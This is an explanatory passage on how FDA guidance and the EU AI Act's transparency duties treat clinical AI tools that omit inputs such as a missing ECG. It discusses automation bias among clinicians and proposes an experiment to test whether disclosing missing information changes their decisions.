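The recommendation on missing inputs helps developers keep software outside device regulation, but disclosing a missing ECG would not exempt a tool for emergencies. The guidance does not set out which rules apply to software that is a device, and its recommendations are not legally binding. The recommendation on missing inputs is still a good description of what a clinician needs to know, whatever the software's legal status.

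### The EU's information duties

According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for deployers to understand their outputs and use them appropriately. The systems must also come with clear and comprehensive instructions. A deployer is a person or organisation, such as a hospital, that uses a system under its own authority.

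Staff can learn from the instructions how a system marks a missing ECG, but not whether a particular patient's ECG is missing. There is a good argument that the duty to make the system transparent requires the output to disclose this, because a hospital can hardly interpret an answer about chest pain if its staff do not know that the model had no ECG. However, the wording of this duty does not mention missing inputs, whereas the FDA's guidance does.

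The EU has postponed these duties, and the new date for a clinical tool depends on which annex of the Act covers it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. Annex III lists particular uses of AI, which in the Act as first adopted included triage of emergency patients. Annex I lists product safety laws, which then included the law on medical devices.

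### Whether clinicians notice a gap

A disclosure is useful only if clinicians would otherwise overlook the gap and if they act on the disclosure. Automation bias is one reason to expect them to overlook it. FDA describes this bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, which can lead people to follow incorrect advice or to fail to act because the system did not prompt them. For example, a busy doctor may not think to look for an ECG if the reply discusses troponin but does not mention that the ECG is missing.

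The agency also states that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. It cites a 2004 aerospace conference paper, written long before hospitals used language models. The principle probably applies to clinicians reading a model's answer, but the paper can't be used to estimate how often they would overlook missing information.

In Duke's experience with doses, the incorrect totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical documentation could spot them. A doctor who is treating a patient, rather than evaluating the output, may be less likely to catch such errors. A missing finding is probably even harder to notice than a wrong total because it leaves nothing on the page to check.

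In a survey of 100 Scout users, respondents reported that the tool had found information they missed when they reviewed the record themselves. This suggests that clinicians overlook things in long records and are therefore less likely to notice when the tool does too. But these were self-reports, and the survey did not test whether users noticed Scout's omissions.

Neither the guidance nor the Duke study compares the decisions clinicians make when they are told that information is missing with those they make when they are not. Researchers could test this by giving clinicians three versions of the same simulated case, all without an ECG. In the first, the AI's reply would not mention the missing ECG. In the second, it would carry a general disclaimer, and in the third, it would state that the ECG was missing and where to find it. Researchers would mainly measure how many clinicians obtained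 an ECG before deciding on treatment, and how long they took.

The experiment should also include cases with nothing missing, to measure how often the general disclaimer prompts needless checks. It should run for several weeks, because clinicians who read the first disclosure carefully may have stopped reading disclosures by the fiftieth.
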